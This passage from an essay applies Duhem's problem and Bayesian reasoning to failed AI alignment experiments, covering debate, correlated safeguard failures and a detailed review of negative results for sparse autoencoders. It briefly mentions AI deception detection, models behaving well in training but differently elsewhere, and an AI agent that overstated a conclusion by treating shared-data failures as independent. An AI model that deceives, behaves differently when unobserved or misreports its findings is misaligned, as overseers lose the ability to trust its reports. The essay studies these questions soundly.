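times as probable if the core idea is true as it is if the idea is false. From a prior of 0.5, confidence falls to 0.66/1.66, or 0.40.

The same calculation shows that the team should check its auxiliaries next, because better auxiliaries would have made this failure more informative than a larger sample would. If the team had asked four times as many questions and found the same difference, chance would no longer have been a plausible explanation, but confidence would have fallen only to 0.36, the value from Strevens's formula. If it had kept the 400 questions and checked its auxiliaries until it was 90% sure that all of them were true, confidence would have fallen to 0.23.

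### Mayo's objection

Mayo thinks that calculations like Dorling's do not solve Duhem's problem. Swapping the numbers for H and A reverses the verdict, leaving Newton's theory at 0.003 and the assumption about tides almost unchanged. The calculation shows what a person with certain beliefs should conclude, but not whether those beliefs were supported.

She doubts that anyone could justify the inputs. A prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all its rivals, including those that nobody has thought of. The probability of the observed value if Newton is wrong depends on what those unknown rivals would predict. The corresponding probability is easier to estimate for a debate experiment, because the main alternative to "debate raises accuracy by five points" is that debate makes no difference, and anyone can calculate what scores to expect in that case. But "debate does not help"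 also covers the possibility that debate misleads the judge, which would make a low score more probable.

Mayo instead proposes testing the auxiliaries separately from the core idea. A claim passes a *severe test* if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse-fitting result if the claim were false. To blame an auxiliary, a scientist must show that the claim "this auxiliary was false" passes such a test. Strong belief in the core idea is not enough. Mayo accepts Duhem's comparison of the physicist with a doctor but draws a different lesson from it, that a doctor can test a patient for a throat infection without listing every other illness that might cause the symptoms or estimating how probable each one is.

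Mayo's main example is the 1919 solar eclipse. Einstein's theory predicted that light passing near the Sun would bend twice as much as Newton's theory allowed, and the main eclipse results supported Einstein. Several defenders of Newton accepted the measurement but blamed some influence other than gravity. One was the physicist Oliver Lodge, who believed that a Newtonian ether let him communicate with his dead son. Lodge was so sure of Newton that a calculation like Dorling's would have made him almost certain that some other influence was at work. Mayo points out that nobody, including Lodge, treated this certainty as evidence. Physicists instead spent about three years examining each proposed influence separately.

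Anderson, for example, suggested that the Moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then bent the light like a lens. Critics replied that this would have required a large temperature drop that nobody had observed, and that the effect would have been negligible even under more favourable conditions. A proposed cause must be able to produce an effect of the right size and pattern, which Anderson's could not do.

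The same expeditions produced a case in which scientists successfully blamed an auxiliary. One set of photographs, from Sobral in Brazil, seemed to show the smaller Newtonian deflection. Eddington and others argued that the Sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror. They had good evidence, because the observers had noted a serious change of focus when developing the plates. The analysis required knowing the resulting change of scale to within 0.03 millimetres, and they did not know it that precisely for these plates. According to Mayo, Newton's many defenders had every motive to object but could not find grounds to do so.

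Debate researchers can copy the method used against Anderson. If someone blames a failure on the judge losing track of long arguments, the team can give the same judge equally long arguments about questions with obvious answers. If the judge follows these easily, length alone probably did not cause the failure. The team should also choose the suspected cause before looking for it in the data, because someone who checks 20 irrelevant factors, each with a 5% chance of appearing important by luck, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does.

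### A Bayesian reply

Bayesians can answer that nothing in their approach prevents them from using severe tests. A separate test of an auxiliary simply changes its probability. Return to the team that gave its auxiliaries a probability of 0.7, and suppose it has a check that detects 90% of faulty setups and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. If the setup passes, the probability that the auxiliaries are true rises to

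(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10) ≈ 0.96.

If the setup passes the check, a failure that rules out "both true" lowers the probability of the core idea from 0.5 to 0.04, compared with 0.23 without the check. If the setup does not pass, the probability of the auxiliaries falls to 0.11 and that of the core idea ends at 0.47, so the failed experiment provides almost no evidence against the core idea. The severity of the check enters the calculation through its 90% detection rate. If the check detected only 20% of faults, a pass would leave the auxiliaries at 0.73, hardly higher than before.

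The two approaches therefore recommend much the same experiments, but they disagree about whether confidence in the core idea may influence the verdict on an auxiliary. Mayo says it may not, and she is right that a researcher's enthusiasm for debate is no evidence of a fault in the code. But a method's success in other laboratories does count as evidence, and it would be odd to ignore it when deciding whether to trust one bad run. Her approach also helps less once the checks are over. Nobody can test every auxiliary severely, and a laboratory deciding whether to continue with debate needs some estimate of how promising it still is.

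Mayo's objection counts heavily against probabilities chosen after seeing the failure. A defender who said nothing about the judge before the experiment can always claim afterwards that it was only 30% likely to be adequate, and so keep the probability of the core idea at 0.41. The defence is more credible if the team wrote down the judge's probability beforehand, and more credible still if they measured it.

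### Measuring the probabilities beforehand

Dietrich and Honenberger describe an example by Elliott Sober in which trial runs supply the likelihoods. A researcher expects a cell to be stained, but it looks unstained under the microscope. The researcher used either microscope P or microscope R but doesn't know which. Tests with 100 stained and 100 unstained cells show how often each microscope makes a cell look unstained.

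| | Microscope P | Microscope R |
|---|---|---|
| Cell is stained | 6 of 100 | 14 of 100 |
| Cell is not stained | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

The observation is about 16 times as probable for an unstained cell as for a stained one under microscope P, and about 7 times as probable under microscope R. It is therefore strong evidence against the cell being stained, but very weak evidence about which microscope the researcher used. These factors can be obtained without consulting anyone's personal beliefs.

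A machine learning team can do the same with methods whose effects it already knows. Suppose it runs its experiment 50 times on a method that gives a real five-point gain, and the experiment detects the gain 40 times. Suppose the experiment also reports a gain 5% of the time when there is none. A new method would then fail 20% of the time if it works and 95% of the time if it doesn't, so a failure lowers a prior of 0.5 to 0.17. If the experiment had detected the known gain only 10 times out of 50, the same failure would lower the prior only to 0.46. But the known method and the new one may need different settings, so a setup that is sensitive to one method's gain may still miss the other's.

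The search for the Higgs boson, the last undiscovered particle of the standard theory of particle physics, shows how precise a negative result can be when researchers know how sensitive their instruments are. As *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* explains, the theory did not predict the particle's mass, but it did predict how a particle of any given mass would form and decay. Physicists could therefore calculate which masses each collider should have been able to detect. When the Large Electron–Positron Collider at CERN found no significant signal, they concluded that the particle could not be lighter than 114.4 GeV (a unit of particle mass), not that it did not exist. The Tevatron, in the United States, excluded a small range around 160 GeV, and the Large Hadron Collider soon excluded 200 to 600 GeV. In 2012 two separate detectors at the Large Hadron Collider each found a strong signal near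 126 GeV, and the particle appeared in two different kinds of decay, so a fault in one instrument could hardly explain the result.

The debate team could report its failure in the same form. Its observed difference of −1 point has a 95% confidence interval from about −7.7 to 5.7 points. The experiment therefore excludes a gain of eight points with this judge and these questions, but not the five-point gain the team had predicted.

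### Several failures in a row

Researchers seldom abandon an idea after one failure, so it matters how failures add up. Suppose an experiment can succeed only if the core idea and all the auxiliaries are true, and that it then succeeds half the time. If the auxiliaries are all true with probability 0.7, an experiment testing a true core idea succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. It fails with probability 0.65, compared with 1 if the core idea is false.

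When each experiment uses fresh auxiliaries, such as new code, a new judge and new questions, the probability that a true idea fails n times is 0.65ⁿ. From a prior of 0.5, the posterior is

0.65ⁿ / (0.65ⁿ + 1).

The calculation changes if all the experiments rely on one auxiliary assumption. This assumption has a 0.3 probability of being false, in which case every experiment fails. If it is true, each experiment independently fails half the time. The probability that a true idea fails all n experiments is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5ⁿ.

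| Number of failures | Confidence with fresh auxiliaries | Confidence with one shared auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Any larger number | Approaches 0 | Never below 0.23 |

Strevens's formula gives the floor of 0.23 for these priors. A long series of failures with the same auxiliary can establish beyond doubt that the idea or the auxiliary is false, but not which one.

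Testing the shared auxiliary directly is more useful than repeating the experiment. After four failures, confidence in the core idea is 0.26, and a thousand more failures would lower it only to 0.23. If the team instead finds that the shared auxiliary was true, confidence falls from 0.26 to 0.06. If the team finds that it was false, confidence returns to 0.5, because the four experiments would have failed whether or not the core idea was true.

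Most real series of experiments fall between the two columns. If four failures form two pairs that each share one auxiliary, the posterior is 0.18. The two early studies by Parrish and colleagues shared several auxiliaries, including the assumption that debate would help judges who could search the story themselves. With only two failures, sharing makes little difference, and confidence falls to about 0.3 either way. Sharing matters more for the AI agent that rejected six ways of detecting unfamiliar data after testing them mostly on artificial shifts, and that wrote its conclusion as if the six failures had been independent. With the illustrative figures above, six failures with fresh auxiliaries would lower confidence to 0.07, but six that depended on the same unsuitable data would lower it only to 0.24.

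Readers with different priors will end with different posteriors, even if they agree about everything else. Four failures with fresh auxiliaries are about 0.18 times as probable if the idea is true as they are if it is false. Given that likelihood ratio, a reader who began at 0.8 should end at 0.42, and one who began at 0.2 should end at 0.04. A team that reports the ratio and the assumptions behind it lets readers apply it to their own priors.

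### Assumptions that alignment techniques share

Different alignment techniques can depend on the same assumption, so their failures may be less independent than they look. Dung and Mai study a closely related problem, whether the safeguards on an AI system would fail together. They imagine ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection.

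Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. One condition is that checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. By their analysis, this would undermine RLHF, its AI-feedback variant, debate, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. It would not undermine representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Models may also behave well in training but differently elsewhere, which Dung and Mai think could defeat all but one of the seven techniques. They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments.

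Their comparison can also help interpret failed experiments. Suppose a laboratory tries RLHF, AI feedback, debate and weak-to-strong generalisation on a set of research problems, and all four fail. If checking answers to these problems is as hard as producing them, that alone may explain all four failures. The results then resemble the right-hand column of the table above, and the laboratory has learned much less than it would from four independent failures. A failure of representation engineering on the same problems would need a different explanation, so it would add more information than the failure of a fifth technique based on feedback.

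It also matters whether researchers can test the core idea where the shared assumption holds. If they happened to choose problems that are unusually hard to check, they can choose others, and the core idea deserves another test. But if people will find it just as hard to check the work of any highly capable system, the assumption is false wherever developers most need these techniques. Blaming the assumption would then be no defense of the claim that feedback can keep such systems safe, because that claim depends on the assumption. A shared assumption is a reason to keep confidence in an agenda after a run of failures only if the agenda could succeed in some important setting where the assumption holds. The next section examines whether sparse autoencoders meet this condition.

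### Failures that nobody published

All these calculations treat the known results as the complete record. But a team whose experiment fails may drop the idea without telling anyone, while a team that succeeds writes a paper. Readers who see only the papers will then be too confident in the idea.

A small change to the model above shows how large this effect can be. Allow a 5% chance that an experiment succeeds by luck when the core idea or an auxiliary is false. If the idea is true, an experiment now succeeds with a probability of

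0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.365.

If the idea is false, it succeeds with a probability of 0.05. A single published success therefore raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.88. But if ten teams tried the idea, each with its own auxiliaries, and only the one that succeeded published, someone who knew all ten results would give the idea a probability of 0.16. If all ten teams had relied on one shared auxiliary, the probability would be 0.24, because a fault in that auxiliary could explain the nine failures.

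Some abandoned runs should not count as separate failures. If a researcher tries nine learning rates that fail before finding one that works, every run uses the same code, model and data, and the core idea may never have implied that the first nine would succeed. Readers should worry most about failures by separate teams that made a fair attempt and then gave up.

Published failures may also be stronger evidence against the core idea than the average failure. A team that expects reviewers to blame its code has a reason to check the code thoroughly before submitting a negative result, so its auxiliary assumptions may be better tested. This depends on how demanding the reviewers are, and a quick negative result posted online may have had no such checks.

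When failures go unpublished, researchers also lack the information they need to estimate how reliable auxiliaries usually are. The 0.7 in these examples is an assumption. To replace it with a measurement, researchers would need to know how often methods that eventually worked had first failed because of a bug, a poor setting or an unsuitable model. Xu and colleagues provided this kind of evidence when they reported PPO's scores before each of their three changes. If other teams published the failed versions of their successful methods, anyone judging a new failure could start from a known error rate.

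## Sparse autoencoders: locating the blame for a run of negative results

In 2025, several teams reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than simpler tools at practical tasks, and often did worse. All of these tests relied on the assumption that the SAEs had found the concepts a language model uses. If they had not, that could be the common cause of most of the failures. Researchers have since tested the assumption on artificial data, where they know the right concepts, and found that SAEs often get them wrong even in conditions that should favor SAEs.

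### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every input token at each layer. Each list has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A single number usually responds to several unrelated concepts, so nobody can read the model's concepts directly from the list.

The linear representation hypothesis, that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, suggests a way around this. The activations would then be roughly the sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present:

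a ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N.

Here a is the list of activations, d₁ to d_N are the directions for N concepts, and c₁ to c_N are their strengths, most of which are zero. At the word "Paris", for example, the sum might include directions for "city", "France" and "proper noun".

A model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in its list of activations, as long as the concepts' directions are nearly at right angles and few concepts are present at once. Researchers call this superposition. It makes the concepts hard to recover, because many combinations of them can add up to the same activations. SAE training favors combinations with few active concepts.

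An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activations into a much longer list f, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from it:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)
â = W_dec f + b_dec.

The SAE learns the matrices W and the offsets b, while σ sets weak values to zero. Each entry of f is a *latent*. Each latent has its own direction, which is a column of W_dec, and these directions together form the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises

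‖a − â‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty for using many latents, and λ sets its weight. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the strongest few latents. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B might have 73,728 latents, of which 160 are active on a typical token. Researchers work out what a latent represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

This formula does not compare the SAE's directions with the model's concepts. SAE users assume that a network that can rebuild the activations from a few latents must have found those concepts. They cannot check this directly in a real model, because nobody has a list of its true concepts.

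### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reported a test of whether SAEs were useful in practice. The team had put a lot of work into SAEs. It reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems, such as detecting deception by an AI system, they should already do something useful that simpler tools could not.

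The task was to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations of the chat model Gemma 2 9B. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 requests and checked them on another 1,014 of the same kind. It then tested them on 3,850 out-of-distribution requests, which used new phrasings.

The team compared an SAE probe, which uses only one or a few latents, with a baseline linear probe, which uses all the activations. They expected the linear probe to have an advantage on familiar requests because it uses labels, but also to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They expected an SAE probe with only a few latents to do better on new phrasings because it would be limited to the concepts that matter.

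The team measured performance by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on the new phrasings. Probes that used a single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe handled familiar requests almost perfectly but was distinctly worse on the new phrasings, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The gap was usually small once the probe had five or more latents, so the SAEs had kept most of the relevant information. But SAEs take much more compute to train than a linear probe, and the probes built on them still performed worse.

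### Checking the auxiliary assumptions

Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs had been trained on the wrong data. They had used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. The versions for the chat model were trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies, so these SAEs might have missed concepts that matter mainly in chat.

The team tested this by training new SAEs on chat data alone and by fine-tuning the old ones on it. Both improved the results, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. The original SAEs therefore accounted for part of the gap, and testing only those would have made the method look worse than it was. Further changes, such as adding the probe's training requests to the SAE's data, made no significant difference, although the results were noisy enough to hide a small one.

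The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction â instead of the original activations. This probe can draw on every latent, so using too few latents cannot explain a poor score. It scored about 0.002 lower than the ordinary linear probe on familiar requests and 0.048 lower on the new phrasings. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data narrowed the second gap to 0.039. The SAEs had lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests, and fine-tuning restored only a little of it.

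The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect. In an early version of the experiment, one of the most useful latents seemed to respond to question marks. The team then found that only the harmless examples included questions, and removed such clues before training either kind of probe. If the SAE had not revealed these clues, the linear probe would probably have relied on them and done worse on new phrasings.

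About half the gap remained unexplained. Smith and colleagues listed four possible causes, which place the fault in different parts of the experiment.

| Possible cause | Where the fault would lie |
|---|---|
| "Harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | The choice of task, or the whole approach of using a few latents |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts, but not cleanly | SAE training |
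| Some of the relevant directions are missing from the dictionary | SAE training |
| The dictionary represents misleading patterns as well as it represents relevant concepts | The way the probe selects latents |

They guessed that several of these causes were at work. The reconstruction result favours missing directions, since even a probe with access to every latent lost information. But it does not rule out the first cause, because the direction the linear probe found may blend many concepts, and then a few latents would do worse even if the SAE were perfect.

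The team also came to doubt its prediction, because it was no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new phrasings. The prediction relied on an untested auxiliary assumption that if SAEs find the model's concepts, a few of those concepts will generalise better.

### Stronger baselines on 113 datasets

A single task may happen to suit SAEs badly, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on many tasks. According to a summary by Kantamneni and Engels, they gathered 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They did most of the work with Gemma 2 9B and Gemma Scope, but repeated the main results on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

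They wanted to know whether SAEs would help someone who already had other tools. For each dataset, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the activations, picked the one that did best on validation data and measured its AUROC on test data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection and test. Any rise in test AUROC measures the SAEs' contribution.

They expected SAEs to contribute little when clean data was plentiful, so they also made the tasks harder in ways that should favour a method that already has meaningful concepts to work with. They cut the number of examples to as few as two, made one answer as rare as 5%, flipped up to half the labels, and tested on data from a different domain. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve results in any of these conditions.

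Several early successes shrank or disappeared under fairer comparisons. SAE probes had seemed to win on datasets with very noisy labels, but only because the researchers had picked the better method by its test score. Validation scores did not reliably predict which method would win. In another experiment, taking each latent's highest value anywhere in a text raised the share of comparisons that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline used only the last token. Against a baseline that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

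Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had "really wanted SAEs to win". This makes their negative result more credible, because they had good reason to look for faults that put SAEs at a disadvantage. They also found that newer SAE designs reconstructed activations more accurately than older ones but were hardly better at these tasks.

Smith and colleagues cite other negative results from about the same time. Farrell and colleagues had poor results when they used SAEs to make a model forget selected knowledge. In *AxBench*, simple baselines were better than SAEs at steering a model's behaviour. Apollo Research found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes did. There were also a few successes. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found SAEs slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, again when they took each latent's highest value over the whole text.

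Smith and colleagues did not think any one of these failures was strong evidence, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. But they worried about how few clear successes there were. If SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives.

How strongly the failures count as evidence together depends on the claim being tested. The DeepMind and Kantamneni studies used the same model and the same collection of SAEs, and Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. Because the failures share a doubtful auxiliary assumption, they are weaker evidence against the underlying hypothesis than independent failures would be. But Smith and colleagues were mainly judging whether SAEs in their current form would transform interpretability, and a fault common to current SAEs would explain why they keep failing without making them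 any more useful.

### Artificial data in which the linear hypothesis is true

These failures may have occurred because real models don't represent concepts as directions, in which case no SAE could find them. To test SAEs without this possible problem, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated artificial activations by adding up known directions, so that the linear representation hypothesis was true by construction.

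Their standard dataset has 16,384 concepts in a space of 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at once. To make it more realistic, they made some concepts much more common than others and made some likely to occur together. They also arranged many of them in hierarchies, like "golden retriever" under "dog" and "dog" under "animal".

They matched each latent to the concept whose direction was closest to its own, and used F1, the measure applied earlier to debate judges, to score how well the latent detected that concept. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts.

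The comparison favours the probes because they had labels and could learn a cut-off for each concept, while any SAE latent above zero counted as detecting its concept. The SAEs were also small, with 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, and an SAE with too few latents tends to blend several concepts into one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this shortage as part of the problem to solve, because they think SAEs for real language models always have fewer latents than the model has concepts.

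The result changes how much the earlier failures should count against the linear hypothesis. Suppose a reader gave the hypothesis a prior of 0.5, and expected SAEs to match linear probes with a probability of 0.6 if it was true and 0.1 if it was false. A failure would then lower the hypothesis to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

After seeing SynthSAEBench, the reader might decide that SAEs would match probes only 15% of the time even if the hypothesis was true. The same failure would then leave it at

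0.85 / (0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 0.49,

almost where it began.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and conclude that the bottleneck is in the design and training of SAEs, "not in the representation hypothesis". This is right for their artificial data. Their experiment shows that faulty SAEs are enough to cause failures, but in real models the hypothesis could also be false. They acknowledge that some concepts may not be linear, and that nobody knows how many concepts a real model has or how strongly they are correlated.

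### Too few active latents

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its L0, the average number of latents active per token. Researchers usually treat this as a trade-off in which more active latents give a better reconstruction and fewer are easier to interpret. In a second paper, *Sparse but Wrong* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong concepts.

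They began with five artificial concepts, of which two were present on average. One concept tended to occur with the other four. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five directions perfectly. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started the SAE from the correct directions, but training moved it away from them. The latents for the other four concepts each absorbed some of the concept that tended to occur with them. An SAE that cannot use a separate latent for every concept present reduces its average error by blending concepts that often appear together.

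A latent can also absorb a negative amount of a concept that rarely occurs with the one it represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a latent for French poetry that includes a negative amount of "Harry Potter". They suspect that this mixing partly explains the poor results of steering models with SAEs, since strengthening one latent would then change many unrelated concepts at once.

A larger example had 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here that would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary does not minimise the expected error.

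On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAE probes did best with about 200 active latents. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100, which may partly explain some of the negative results. Raising L0 (the number of active latents) late in training does not reliably fix this, because artificial SAEs fully recovered when L0 started too high but never when it started too low.

Nobody can count the concepts in a real model, so the paper proposes an indirect check. Latents that blend the same concepts point in more similar directions, so the average similarity between latents should be lowest near the correct L0. The check worked on the artificial data. On real models the minimum was sometimes broad, so the check is better at ruling out an L0 that is much too low than at finding the best one.

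The choice of L0 is unlikely to explain all the negative results. *Sparse but Wrong* does not show that an SAE with the best L0 would match a linear probe. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried L0 values from 15 to 45, a range that includes the true average of 34, and no SAE design scored above about 0.88.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, provide stronger evidence that something else is wrong. They used artificial data with 3,200 independent concepts in 100 dimensions, and SAEs with 3,200 latents and L0 set to the true average of 20. These choices ruled out too few latents, the wrong L0 and correlated concepts as explanations for poor results.

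When all concepts were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three recovered almost none; BatchTopK, for example, found three of the 3,200. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, which researchers might have taken as a sign that the designs were working.

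The two teams disagree about which design is best. Matryoshka came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests on SynthSAEBench, which did not include TopK. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. They used a different measure and different training settings, and either could explain the disagreement. A claim that one design finds concepts better than another therefore depends on auxiliary assumptions about the measure and the training settings.

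### The encoder or the dictionary

An SAE could fail because its dictionary contains the wrong directions, or because its encoder picks the wrong latents for a particular input even when the directions are right. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* by replacing one part at a time.

Even if a model represents every concept as a direction, a linear probe may be unable to detect each one, because superposition squeezes many concepts into few dimensions. By one estimate, if there are a million concepts and 100 are present at once, a nonlinear method could recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method would need about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000. A linear method could therefore fail even if the concepts are represented linearly.

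Their artificial test used new combinations of familiar concepts. In a small version with three concepts, A, B and C, the training data pairs A with B and B with C, and the test data pairs A with C. A detector for A may learn to rely on B, because A always appeared with B in training, and then fail when A appears with C.

To replace the encoder, they used FISTA, an older algorithm. An SAE's encoder applies the same learned formula to every input. FISTA instead starts afresh each time and adjusts the latents step by step until a few of them reproduce the activations. The team tried it with different dictionaries:

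- With the true dictionary, FISTA's output allowed a simple classifier to reach an accuracy of about 0.97 on new combinations, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000.
- With a dictionary that an SAE had learned, FISTA did not do meaningfully better than the SAE's own encoder.

The first result shows that the task was solvable. The second shows that a better encoder does not help when the directions are wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found faults in both parts of the SAEs but concluded that the dictionary was what limited performance.

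They also tried an older way of learning the dictionary, which alternates between running FISTA and adjusting the directions. With up to 500 concepts, it did well on new combinations, reaching 0.92 compared with 0.83 for a linear probe. With 5,000 concepts, it also learned poor directions and recovered the concepts about as badly as SAEs did. In a test with 100 concepts, more data helped the older method a lot but did not close the gap for SAEs. No method in the study learned a good dictionary for thousands of concepts, so the problem is not specific to SAEs.

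*Sparse but Wrong* describes one way that SAEs can learn wrong directions, so the two explanations are compatible. Neither fully explains the DeepMind experiment. On Barin-Pacela and colleagues' artificial data, linear probes also failed on new combinations of concepts, but DeepMind's linear probe scored 0.999 on new phrasings. Perhaps the new phrasings did not combine concepts in new ways, or perhaps harmful intent is unusually easy to detect with a linear probe.

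The differences were small on real activations. Across eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%. These tests used familiar kinds of text because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from training. The results show that the older method works on a real model, but they don't show that a poor dictionary caused the SAEs' failures on unfamiliar data.

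### Scores that partly random SAEs can match

If SAEs often learn the wrong directions, it is puzzling that they had done so well on the usual tests of quality. Korznikov and colleagues suspected that these tests were too easy. On Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values:

- In the *frozen decoder* version, every latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
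- In the *frozen encoder* version, random numbers largely determine which inputs activate each latent, and training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The table gives average scores for the BatchTopK design over three training runs. Explained variance measures reconstruction. The probing scores are the accuracies of classifiers that use one latent or five, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing test changes one fact about a subject through the latents and checks whether other facts stay the same.

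| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict, from a short description of a latent, which texts will activate it. The ordinary SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests do not establish that an SAE has found meaningful concepts.

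The conclusion is sound, but the claim that the baselines "match" ordinary SAEs is too strong. It relies on picking the best random version for each measure, and no single version comes close on all of them. Ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for editing. For probing with five latents, the ordinary SAE in the table was five points ahead of the best random version.

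The baselines are also only partly random. In both decoder versions, the encoder can still learn which inputs should activate a latent, and the interpretability score depends on that. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. A soft-frozen direction can also start at right angles to a concept and end with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it while still satisfying the constraint.

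The study therefore mainly weakens the earlier evidence for SAEs, since an SAE could have achieved much of its score without finding the right directions. It does not show that SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train the three random versions alongside it and report the difference on each measure.

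### What the failures count against

The SAE method has lost the most support. All three groups that used artificial data found that common SAE designs can learn wrong or blended directions even when the linear hypothesis is true, and two of them found that good reconstruction can hide this. They differ on how much to blame the sparsity setting, the number of latents or the training method. The evidence from real models is less direct, but it is enough to show that a good reconstruction does not guarantee a correct dictionary. None of this evidence rules out a better way of training SAEs.

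SAEs have also lost support as a practical tool. A linear probe is the better default for detecting a known concept with labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues note that their results do not rule out other uses. The most promising is finding something nobody thought to look for, since a probe needs labels for a concept someone has already chosen.

The DeepMind team's discovery about question marks is an example. Kantamneni and Engels used SAEs to find similar clues in other datasets, then found them again with an ordinary probe by checking which words in general text it responded to most. But they found the SAE considerably easier to use, and doubted the probe would reveal a clue that was only the second or third most important. A fair test of this use would give two groups of researchers the same flawed datasets and a short deadline, but give SAEs to only one group.

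The SAE failures provide almost no evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. The linear probe's success is some evidence that harmful intent is easy to read from the activations, but it does not show that each concept has its own direction, because the probe's direction may blend many concepts. There is more direct evidence against the strictest version of the hypothesis. As *Sparse but Wrong* notes, Engels and colleagues found that models represent some concepts in a circle rather than along a single line.

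The future of SAEs depends on whether they can learn a good dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues showed that having the true dictionary is enough on artificial data, but nobody has shown how to learn one for the concepts in a large language model. Blaming the dictionary therefore means that SAEs might still work, but it gives little reason to expect that they will.

But researchers can test this explanation. If the dictionary is at fault, an SAE that recovers most of the concepts in SynthSAEBench should also come closer to the linear probe's performance on harmful requests with new phrasings. If successive SAEs recovered steadily more of the concepts but came no closer to the probe, a poor dictionary would become a less plausible explanation. There would then be more reason to doubt the DeepMind team's original expectation that a few clean concepts generalise better than a probe that uses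 all the activations.

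## When added assumptions make a research agenda unfalsifiable

Defenders of SAEs can answer any negative result by saying that a better SAE would have succeeded. They may be right, since the experiments on artificial data showed real faults in current designs. But if nothing limits how often they can give this answer, the agenda becomes unfalsifiable, meaning no possible result would count against it.

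### Claims that no number of failures can refute

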